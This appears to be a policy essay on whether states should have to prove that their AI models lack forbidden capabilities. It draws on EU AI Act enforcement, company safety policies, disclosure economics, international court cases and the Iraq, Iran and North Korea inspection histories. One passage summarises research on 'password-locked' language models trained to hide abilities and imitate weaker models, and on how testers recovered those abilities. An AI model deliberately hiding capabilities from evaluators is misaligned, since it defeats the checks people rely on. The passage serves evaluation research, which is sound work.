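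The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models never released to the public may fall under the Act.

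Two critics doubt that the legal rules settle much. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance and safety. Providers decide when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing requires them to report these as decisions. So even when the provider bears the burden of proof, the regulator may be judging its rebuttal by standards the provider helped to set.

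### Company policies for capabilities that nobody can rule out

Some AI companies have applied a similar presumption to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, originally tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had to apply the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if staff had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

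When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, staff had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, which are meant to prevent theft of the model and stop people from using it to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had been able to rule out that need for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. They applied the protections to Opus 4 anyway, and said they might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". Staff did have enough evidence to rule out the need for the next level of protection, whose threshold was further away.

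OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company's threshold for high capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but treated it as having reached the threshold and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

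In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, Anthropic had promised to address the uncertainty by publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

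Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The original had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company had hoped that capability thresholds would give the whole industry clear points at which to act, but it encountered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, centres on regular risk reports, external review and a roadmap of safety goals, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. The company has also clarified that it can still pause development when the policy does not require it.

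A company can presume that its model has a dangerous capability because it loses little if it is wrong. If Claude Opus 4 never needed the stronger protections, Anthropic needlessly spent money on security, used somewhat more computing power and blocked some legitimate questions. But it could still sell the model, and it gained practice with safeguards that later models might need. A state that fails to rebut a presumption might have to delete its model or face sanctions, and it may not recover its losses if it is later cleared.

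Acting on suspicion is justified when the probability of a violation exceeds C_F/(C_F + C_M), where C_F is the harm from acting unnecessarily and C_M is the harm from missing a violation. Suppose the evidence leaves a 2% chance that a model exceeds a limit. If unnecessary safeguards do a thousandth as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is about 0.1%, and adding them is clearly right. If unnecessary sanctions do a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold is about 9%, and imposing them is a mistake. Presuming the capability can therefore be sensible when it leads to safeguards or monitoring but harmful when it leads to punishment.

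Companies also judge their own models. When Anthropic's staff could not rule out a capability, nobody suspected them of using the finding to weaken a competitor. A state that rejects a rival's evidence of inability may have that motive, so a treaty would need a judge that both sides trust.

### What an inability argument contains

A rebuttal would probably be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. In *Safety Cases*, published in 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

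A developer can rebut a presumption that its AI system has a capability only by showing that the system lacks it. This is awkward for a treaty, because Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely less on showing inability and more on other arguments for safety as AI systems grew more powerful.

Also in 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For a treaty that forbids models from carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help, the argument might go as follows.

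**Risk models.** The state lists the ways a model could cause the harm. For example, the model could break into an electricity company's network and shut down part of the grid.

For each risk model, the state identifies proxy tasks that the AI would have to do to cause the harm, such as finding a flaw in the company's software, gaining an administrator's access and taking over the control system. Testers can safely measure the AI's performance on these tasks in a copy of a network.

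The state specifies the tools, time and computing power that the model gets in the tests. These should at least match what a real attacker could provide.

**Results.** The state reports that the model failed the tasks, and how many times it tried.

To rule out one route to an attack, the state only has to show that the model reliably fails one essential step, since the model would need to complete them all. But the state has to do this for every route, and it can't prove that its list of routes is complete. A skilled attacker may also find a way around a step that looked essential.

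Small doubts about each part of the argument add up. If the state is 95% sure of each of the risk models, the proxy tasks, the settings and the results, and these doubts are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 81%. To reach 99% overall, the state would need about 99.75% confidence in each part. More trials raise confidence only in the results.

The settings are the weakest part for most models, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A state could support its claim by checking whether its testers can find abilities deliberately hidden in a model. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024 with "password-locked" language models, which they trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Training a locked model on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored its full performance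 without the password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

A treaty body could ask inspectors to pass such a test before it gave any weight to their failure to find a capability. But Greenblatt and colleagues cautioned that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which human experts may be unable to write for abilities beyond their own. This problem would apply to a treaty limit on superhuman capabilities.

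An inability argument is most convincing for a model far below the limit. If a model can't find simple flaws in small programs even with expert help, few people would believe that it can take down a power grid. If a model succeeds at most of the steps and narrowly fails the last one, the argument depends on the details of the test setup. The rule would therefore clear weak models at moderate expense, but the strongest compliant models, which states are likely to value most, would still be presumed to have the capability.

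### When silence counts against a state

If a state offers no rebuttal, others may conclude that it has something to hide. Economists have studied when that inference is sound.

In a 1981 paper, *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to a buyer. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. If buyers offered silent sellers a price based on average quality, those with better than average products would prove it and ask for more. This would lower the average quality among the silent sellers, and with it the price they could get. The best of them would then have a reason to disclose too, and this would repeat until the only sellers still silent were those with the worst products, who had nothing to gain from disclosure. A buyer can therefore treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, which is called sceptical reading.

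Milgrom and John Roberts extended the argument in 1986 in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. A sceptical decision maker can reach the right answer with only a biased source of information, but has to know which facts the source could disclose and which outcome it prefers. The decision maker needs less of this sophistication when informed parties with opposed interests compete. This would favour a treaty that lets rival states submit their own tests of a model alongside those of its developer.

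The argument fails if an honest party may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye considered managers who may or may not have received information about their company's value, where investors can't tell whether they have. Managers with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news. Investors lower their estimate of a silent company, but not all the way to the worst case. An AI developer often resembles the manager with no news, since it may be unable to establish the upper limit of its own model's capabilities.

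Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *v* be the prior probability that a state has violated the limit, and *q* the share of compliant states that can prove compliance and do so. If no violator can produce a false proof, then

P(violation | silence) = *v*/(*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *q*)).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 states (5%) are violators. If 20% of the 950 compliant states can prove compliance, 190 do so and the other 760 stay silent, as do the 50 violators. About 6% of the silent states are then violators, barely more than the original 5%. If 95% of the compliant states can prove compliance, only about 48 of them stay silent, and 51% of the silent states are violators.

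| Compliant states that prove compliance | Violators among silent states |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

As the share of compliant states that prove compliance grows, the probability that a silent state is in violation rises slowly at first and then steeply. An inspecting party that acts at a 10% probability of violation could act on silence alone only if more than about 53% of compliant states proved compliance. One that acts at 50% would need about 95%.

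For AI capabilities, *q* is probably low near the limit. *q* also counts only states willing to prove compliance. If 95% could prove it but half of those refused because the evidence would reveal where their chips are or how they train models, *q* would be about 48%, and only 9% of the silent states would be violators.

Relaxing the standard of proof raises *q*, but it also lets a share *r* of violators pass. The odds that a silent state is a violator are then the prior odds multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). If an easier test lets 95% of compliant states and half of violators pass, 34% of the silent states are violators, down from 51%. Of the roughly 930 states that pass, 25 are violators. A presumption works well only with a test that nearly all compliant states pass and nearly all violators fail, and such a test would settle most cases under any default rule.

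### How international courts treat negative facts

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, the accusing state would initially bear the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, generally requires the party that asserts a fact to prove it. The Court has considered several times what to do when the other party holds the evidence.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after two of its warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because that control kept Britain from gathering evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt.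 Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines, so the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them.

In that case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. A state that withholds chip locations or training methods from inspectors could cite this as precedent.

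The Court went further in the *Diallo* case in 2010. Guinea accused the Democratic Republic of the Congo of arresting and expelling Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, without the procedural protections the law required. Guinea would have had to prove that officials had not done certain things, such as telling Diallo the reasons for his arrest. The Court reasoned that a claimant can't generally be expected to prove such a negative, while a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed the procedure. But the Court refused to make this a fixed rule and held that the burden depends on the type of facts in dispute. Congo produced no evidence that it had told Diallo the reasons for his arrest, and lost on that point.

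*Diallo* supports putting some burdens on the inspected state. If a treaty requires developers to log their training runs and test each model in a set way, a compliant state will have the records, and the inspecting party can fairly expect to see them. But a presumption of capability reverses the Court's reasoning by relieving the accuser of proving a positive fact, that the model can do something, and requiring the accused to prove the negative.

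The danger of the activity alone may not justify that reversal. In the *Pulp Mills* case, also in 2010, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that a pulp mill on their shared river would not cause significant environmental damage. The Court answered that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. States can agree on a different rule, so a presumption in an AI treaty would be lawful, but its drafters would have to write it in explicitly.

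### Testing the case for the presumption

The best argument for presuming the capability has two premises. The developer holds the evidence, so it should bear the risk that the evidence is inadequate. A missed violation may also be irreversible, so doubt should count against the model.

Developers know far more than outsiders about how they built a model, because they have the training data, the logs, the earlier versions and the people who did the work. If they did not bear the burden of proof, they could defeat an inquiry by not cooperating. But even with the best evidence, they may still be unable to prove the limit of a model's capabilities. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4 and every reason to avoid unnecessary safeguards, and its staff still had not determined whether the model was below the threshold.

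The premise therefore supports a narrower presumption. Nearly every compliant state can produce the records that a treaty requires it to keep, so *q* for records is high and refusing to produce them is strong evidence of a violation. Failure to prove inability is much weaker evidence, because many compliant states would fail too. A treaty could treat a missing log as a presumed violation and require more monitoring after an inconclusive test.

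A missed violation is more harmful if its effects cannot be reversed. A state can copy a forbidden model in minutes, and a model that helps to build its successors could put its owner permanently ahead. The presumption is most useful against this danger if it takes effect early. The EU's rule can require notice before training starts, when a state would still have time to stop the run.

The presumption applies to a model only after someone has established the fact that triggers it. A state that trains a model in a hidden data centre never has to rebut the presumption, even though hidden models are the most likely to be deliberate violations, so the burden falls mainly on states that declare their large training runs.

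False accusations can also do irreversible harm, as the war in Iraq showed. And if hardly any state can rebut the presumption, compliant and non-compliant models above the trigger get the same treatment, which removes the incentive to keep such a model within the capability limit. States would still have an incentive to stay below the trigger, where they don't have to prove inability. The capability limit would then become, in effect, a limit on computing power with a rarely used exception. That may be reasonable, since inspectors can verify computing power more easily, but negotiators would have to lower the trigger as the technology improves. If developers learned to reach the forbidden capability with a tenth of the computing power, an unchanged trigger would miss their models.

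## Iraq, Iran and North Korea: what happened when states had to prove an absence

From 1991 to 2003 the UN Security Council required Iraq to prove that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq destroyed almost all of them early in that period but never convinced the Council, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. The case is unusually well documented because American forces captured records and recordings that show what Iraq's leaders knew at the time. Iran and North Korea later faced narrower demands, Iran over missing uranium and North Korea over a complex of tunnels.

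### What Iraq had to prove

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It then had to give them up under international supervision. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the chemical, biological and missile work, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq could not export freely until the Council agreed that it had done everything required, and any permanent member could veto that agreement.

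The resolution did not say how complete the proof had to be. In June 1995 UNSCOM reported that a verified account of every item was "beyond the realm of possibility", because Iraq had fought wars and had destroyed weapons and documents on its own. UNSCOM was still confident that Iraq had no significant banned capability left in missiles or chemical weapons. Two months later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it had hidden for years, and UNSCOM asked for much more.

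In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) put Iraq's complaint to members of the Security Council. Al-Sahaf, the foreign minister, called the distinction between "positive" and "negative" verification incomprehensible. Roughly, negative verification means that inspectors search and find nothing to contradict a declaration, while positive verification means that they find evidence to confirm it. The Iraqis said that hundreds of inspections since the end of 1991 had turned up no banned weapon. UNSCOM wanted documents that confirmed what Iraq had made and destroyed.

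Iraq also wanted a finite list of open questions. UNSCOM had refused in April 1998, arguing that Iraq might settle the items on the list and keep quiet about everything else. It also argued that a list would "effectively transfer the onus of establishing the basic facts from Iraq to the ...". Both sides had a point, since a cheating state could use a list to learn what the inspectors don't know, but an honest state can't tell when it has finished without one.

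The dispute over VX, a nerve agent, was partly about capability. Iraq said it had made about 2.5 tons in five batches in 1988 and 1.5 tons in two batches in 1990, and that every batch had failed. It offered papers from around the end of 1990 as evidence, including a stock list with no VX on it. International experts had concluded from indirect evidence that Iraq was capable of producing VX in quantity, and UNSCOM wanted documents on the 1990 work. Al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, asked how Iraq was supposed to prove that it had not succeeded.

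The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned under Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which found Iraq in material breach of its duties and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach.

The new chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his teams would assume Iraq had banned weapons unless it could prove otherwise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*. Iraq would need convincing evidence, such as documents or testimony, even if it had nothing to declare. Blix reasoned that makers of mustard gas, unlike makers of marmalade, can be expected to keep track of what they produce.

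Earlier inspectors had left a list of items that were "unaccounted for", including 360 tons of chemical agents, 30,000 munitions and 7,000 litres of anthrax. The phrase meant that nobody had adequate evidence of what had happened to these items, but in public debate it often came to mean that Iraq still had them.

### The missing anthrax

Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed its stock in the summer of 1991. It also said it had destroyed the biological programme's records that year. It therefore based its figures largely on staff members' memories and the equipment's capacity, although a production report for 1990 survived.

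Inspectors tried to check Iraq's declared anthrax production against the ingredients it had imported. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration omitted about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. That was enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. By March his staff had written of a strong presumption that about 10,000 litres still existed, more than Iraq admitted ever having made.

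Iraq offered to measure the traces left in the soil where it said it had poured the anthrax away. Blix answered that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had made in the first place. Suppose scientists had estimated the amounts produced and destroyed at 8,500 litres each, with an independent error of 20%, or 1,700 litres, in each figure. The remaining stock is the difference between the two, so the best estimate would have been zero, with an error of about 2,400 litres (1,700 × √2). Even full cooperation at that stage could not have proved that Iraq had no anthrax left.

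After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned the scientists. It learned that members of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax in 1991 within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and had been too frightened to tell the regime. The UN inspectors had correctly suspected that Iraq's account of the destruction was false, but they had wrongly inferred that the anthrax still existed.

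On January 27, 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and that it cooperated better on access than on substance. He said the open questions neither showed that weapons remained nor excluded it. By mid-February his teams had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions. On March 7, 13 days before the invasion began, Blix reported that Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and that the remaining work would take months. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

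In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed production, though it judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to do so once sanctions ended. American forces recovered almost 5,000 old chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, mostly corroded leftovers from the 1980s. A declaration that Iraq had no chemical munitions would therefore have been false, even if its leaders had believed it.

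### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq's trouble began in the spring of 1991, when Hussein Kamel ordered that it declare only what outsiders already knew. He overruled Iraq's weapons scientists, who had advised telling the inspectors everything at once because programmes with thousands of employees were too big to hide. The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described these debates in an Oxford lecture based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors.

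Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment for making nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to one. It still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors didn't know about. Iraqi officials feared that revealing these weapons would provoke an attack, so Iraq secretly burned, blew up or buried them.

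Iraq destroyed the evidence along with the weapons. It would have lacked a convincing record of destroying its anthrax whether it had kept the anthrax or dumped it without records. The lack of proof therefore did little to show which had happened, though any government that believed Iraq had kept good records would have found this damning.

Honest corrections could make matters worse. In 1991 Iraq declared 12,634 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 12,747, because more had turned up at other sites. In December 1995 Iraq gave the inspectors documents showing that it had owned about 13,500 before the war. The new total left a gap, which Iraq put at 500 to 600 shells and attributed to wartime bombing. Blix was still asking about the gap in 2003.

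#### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, gives a name to Iraq's position. Further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, and so did continued denial.

A truthful admission can make inspectors more suspicious of a state. Suppose they put the chance that a state is still hiding weapons at 30%, and the state then admits to an old programme that it had denied. If a state with hidden weapons is four times as likely to have told that lie as a state with nothing left, the probability rises to 63%. The admission settles one question but makes all the state's other statements less believable.

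In early 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of an Iraqi biological weapons programme, and Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it. Hussein Kamel argued that this would reopen every file, because Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations. They compromised by admitting that Iraq had produced the agents but denying that it had ever put them into weapons. Few people could believe the denial, and after Kamel defected Iraq had to admit that it was untrue.

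Saddam Hussein also feared for his own safety. In 1996 UNSCOM set up a section to investigate concealment, and inspectors asked to enter sites belonging to the Republican Guard and the security services. The organisations that had hidden weapons documents also protected the ruler, so a map of their hiding places could have helped someone planning a coup or an air strike. Some scholars think this fear explains Iraq's obstruction in the late 1990s better than any wish to keep weapons. The fear had some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security.

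The same secrecy undermined Iraq's evidence that it had destroyed weapons in 1991. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the security services had carried out much of this secret destruction, and Iraqi officials could not give a convincing account of it because they refused to implicate the services.

Saddam Hussein's regime had less control over its staff than outsiders assumed. When he ordered full cooperation with inspectors, ministers spent hours pleading with officials who suspected that the order was not genuine. Some people hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no banned weapons. Foreign governments assumed that he controlled everything, so they could easily conclude that he had ordered each document to be hidden.

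#### A demand with no reliable end

Iraq also came to doubt that any proof would be enough. This doubt is the central subject of Reid Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (2025). A threat works only if the target believes that complying will stop the punishment, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In August 1991, Saddam Hussein complained to advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

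American statements later confirmed the suspicion. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing the regime official policy. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors but did not rebuild its arsenal, even though the simple theory of deterrence predicts that a state will cheat if it expects punishment either way. Braut-Hegghammer found that when scientists proposed new weapons programmes after the inspectors left, officials turned them down because the work would violate UN resolutions and risk further punishment. Iraq apparently still believed that it would suffer more for being caught with weapons than for being suspected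 of having them. Because of its suspicion, the inspecting side lost access to the country, which was its best means of learning that it was wrong.

### Was the doubt deliberate?

Another explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted his enemies to be unsure. In 2004 he told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. According to Braut-Hegghammer, UN inspectors had suggested a similar motive to the US and British governments as early as 1992.

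The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed such behaviour in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power may have acquired weapons and can refuse inspections, while a big power decides whether to attack. A small power known to be unarmed would lose the protection that doubt gives it and have more reason to acquire weapons. Ambiguity can therefore substitute for arming. The big power may even be better off tolerating some doubt than forcing every state to reveal what it has.

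In the model, a state without weapons can have a reason to refuse inspections. This does not establish that Iraq reasoned this way in the 1990s, and Pauly found no new evidence that it did. Pauly reads the records as showing that Iraqi leaders hid past weapons from the governments that were punishing them, a motive that does not require a third audience. In early 2002, Iraqi officials considered publishing the country's old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Braut-Hegghammer found objections in the correspondence about treaty duties, former suppliers and missile secrets, but she does not report keeping Iran guessing as a reason. An outsider would have seen the same refusal under any of these motives, which is a good reason not to infer weapons from secrecy alone.

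### War on a mistaken suspicion

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to prevent it from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Washington thought would shift the balance of power quickly and greatly. Their 2014 article, *Known Unknowns*, models the decision as one in which a state can secretly invest in weapons that will make it much stronger, and a rival that sees only imperfect signs of this can attack first.

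In the model, preventive war makes sense only if the expected shift in power would do more harm than the war. If a rival could reliably see whether a state was arming, the threat of attack would deter the state from arming and there would be no war. When the evidence of arming is poor, the rival sometimes attacks a state that has not armed.

A stripped-down version shows why. Let *K* be the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and *L* the harm to the rival if the state succeeds in arming. Suppose that the war always stops the programme if there is one. If *v* is the probability that the state is arming, attacking is the cheaper choice when

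*v* × *L* > *K*, or equivalently *v* > *K*/*L*.

In equilibrium, as in an inspection game, the state arms with probability *K*/*L*, just often enough to leave the rival indifferent between attacking and holding back. If the rival would lose five times as much from the weapon as from a preventive war, that probability is 20%. A rival with no useful evidence then attacks an unarmed state in four out of five of its preventive wars. That share rises with the harm the rival expects from the weapon.

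Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War* calls the war accidental but perfectly rational given the situation, though it notes that this explanation assumes the United States lacked good intelligence on Iraq's weapons programme. The political scientist David Lake disputes that the decision to invade was rational. According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, he argues that poor information and untrustworthy promises exist throughout world politics, so they can't explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. Lake blames bias and self-delusion, including American neglect of evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes.

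The timing of the war favours Lake on this point. Inspectors had been back for less than four months, had free access to sites and were asking for a few more months. A government in the model would want that evidence unless waiting was seriously harmful. Supporters of the war thought it was, because they expected the pressure on Iraq to fade once the troops went home. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who think Washington acted mainly for security and those who think it wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, better proof from Iraq might not have prevented the war.

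### The case that pressure worked

Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran, and before 1991 it had come close to building a nuclear weapon without the IAEA noticing. It then lied to inspectors for years. One reading of this record is that the Security Council was right to put the burden of proof on Iraq, and that the results were good.

*After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend, 2003), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that in chemical weapons alone, UNSCOM destroyed more than 38,000 munitions, 690 tons of agents and 3,000 tons of the chemicals used to make them. Friend, a former US defence official, concluded that sanctions and inspections had apparently limited Iraq's programmes so severely that they posed no immediate threat to its neighbours. He also asked whether states whose behaviour is very ambiguous should have to prove a negative, or at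 least meet a higher standard than others.

He contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then supported its account with extensive documents and access to sites. A willing state can do a lot to convince others that it has disarmed. But South Africa came forward voluntarily, and had not first spent years denying evidence that inspectors already held.

Pauly also counts Iraq as a success for non-proliferation. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein at first wanted to resume work on centrifuges, but the threat of renewed force changed his mind. The governments applying the pressure later failed to recognise that it had worked. After Kamel's defection in 1995, Iraqi officials moved their hidden documents to a chicken farm he owned and hinted that inspectors should look there. At the time, this strengthened the impression that Iraq was a skilled deceiver.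 The CIA concluded in 2004 that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

The presumption against Iraq therefore helped get weapons destroyed but was little help in recognising when this had happened. In 1995 inspectors proposed instead to accept some gaps in what they knew about the past and rely on long-term monitoring to catch any new programme. This would have made the unanswerable question of what happened in 1991 matter less. Kamel's revelations a few weeks later made such gaps much harder to accept.

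### Iran and the inability to verify

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under paragraph 19 of the standard text, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 states, may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything, but it must take account of how much assurance the inspections have provided and offer the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

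The Board used this provision against North Korea in 1993 and against Iran on June 12, 2025. The IAEA's resolution on Iran, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), finds the country in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. It separately finds, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

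Iran's duty to explain arose from a positive finding, not a bare suspicion. Inspectors had detected particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and the agency had concluded that three of those places were part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran's explanations were not technically credible, and the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside its control. In Iraq's last round of inspections, by contrast, the duty to explain covered everything.

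The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board put off its formal report to the Security Council and said it supported a diplomatic solution, including the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The timing does not show that the finding caused the strikes. The Board had no power to authorise force, and an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. The finding may have made the strikes easier to defend in public, but it is hard to say how much that mattered.

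The strikes reduced what inspectors could find out. On the day of the vote, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing made that impossible. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

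Attempts to restore access have repeatedly failed. In November 2025 the Board urged Iran to implement safeguards fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On June 10 the Board repeated its Article 19 finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Later that month the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

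By November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the war the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025.

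Iran and Western governments blame each other for the interruption in inspections. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out.

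Both accounts are partly right, since the attacks interrupted monitoring and Iran's refusals have prolonged the gap. Paragraph 19 does not distinguish between these causes, because its only test is whether the agency can verify. That test makes sense for warning other states that material is missing, but it would be an unfair basis for punishment, since a state could be punished because its accusers had bombed the evidence it needed.

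### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies suspected a secret nuclear site in a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the country's main nuclear centre. North Korea denied it and asked for $300 million to allow a visit. The US Congress made funding for the fuel oil promised under the 1994 agreement conditional on progress on the issue, which put the whole deal at risk.

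After months of talks, the two governments agreed on access in March 1999. The United States promised 100,000 tons of food for a potato-growing project and gave several hundred thousand tons more through the World Food Programme. American officials denied that the food was payment for the visit.
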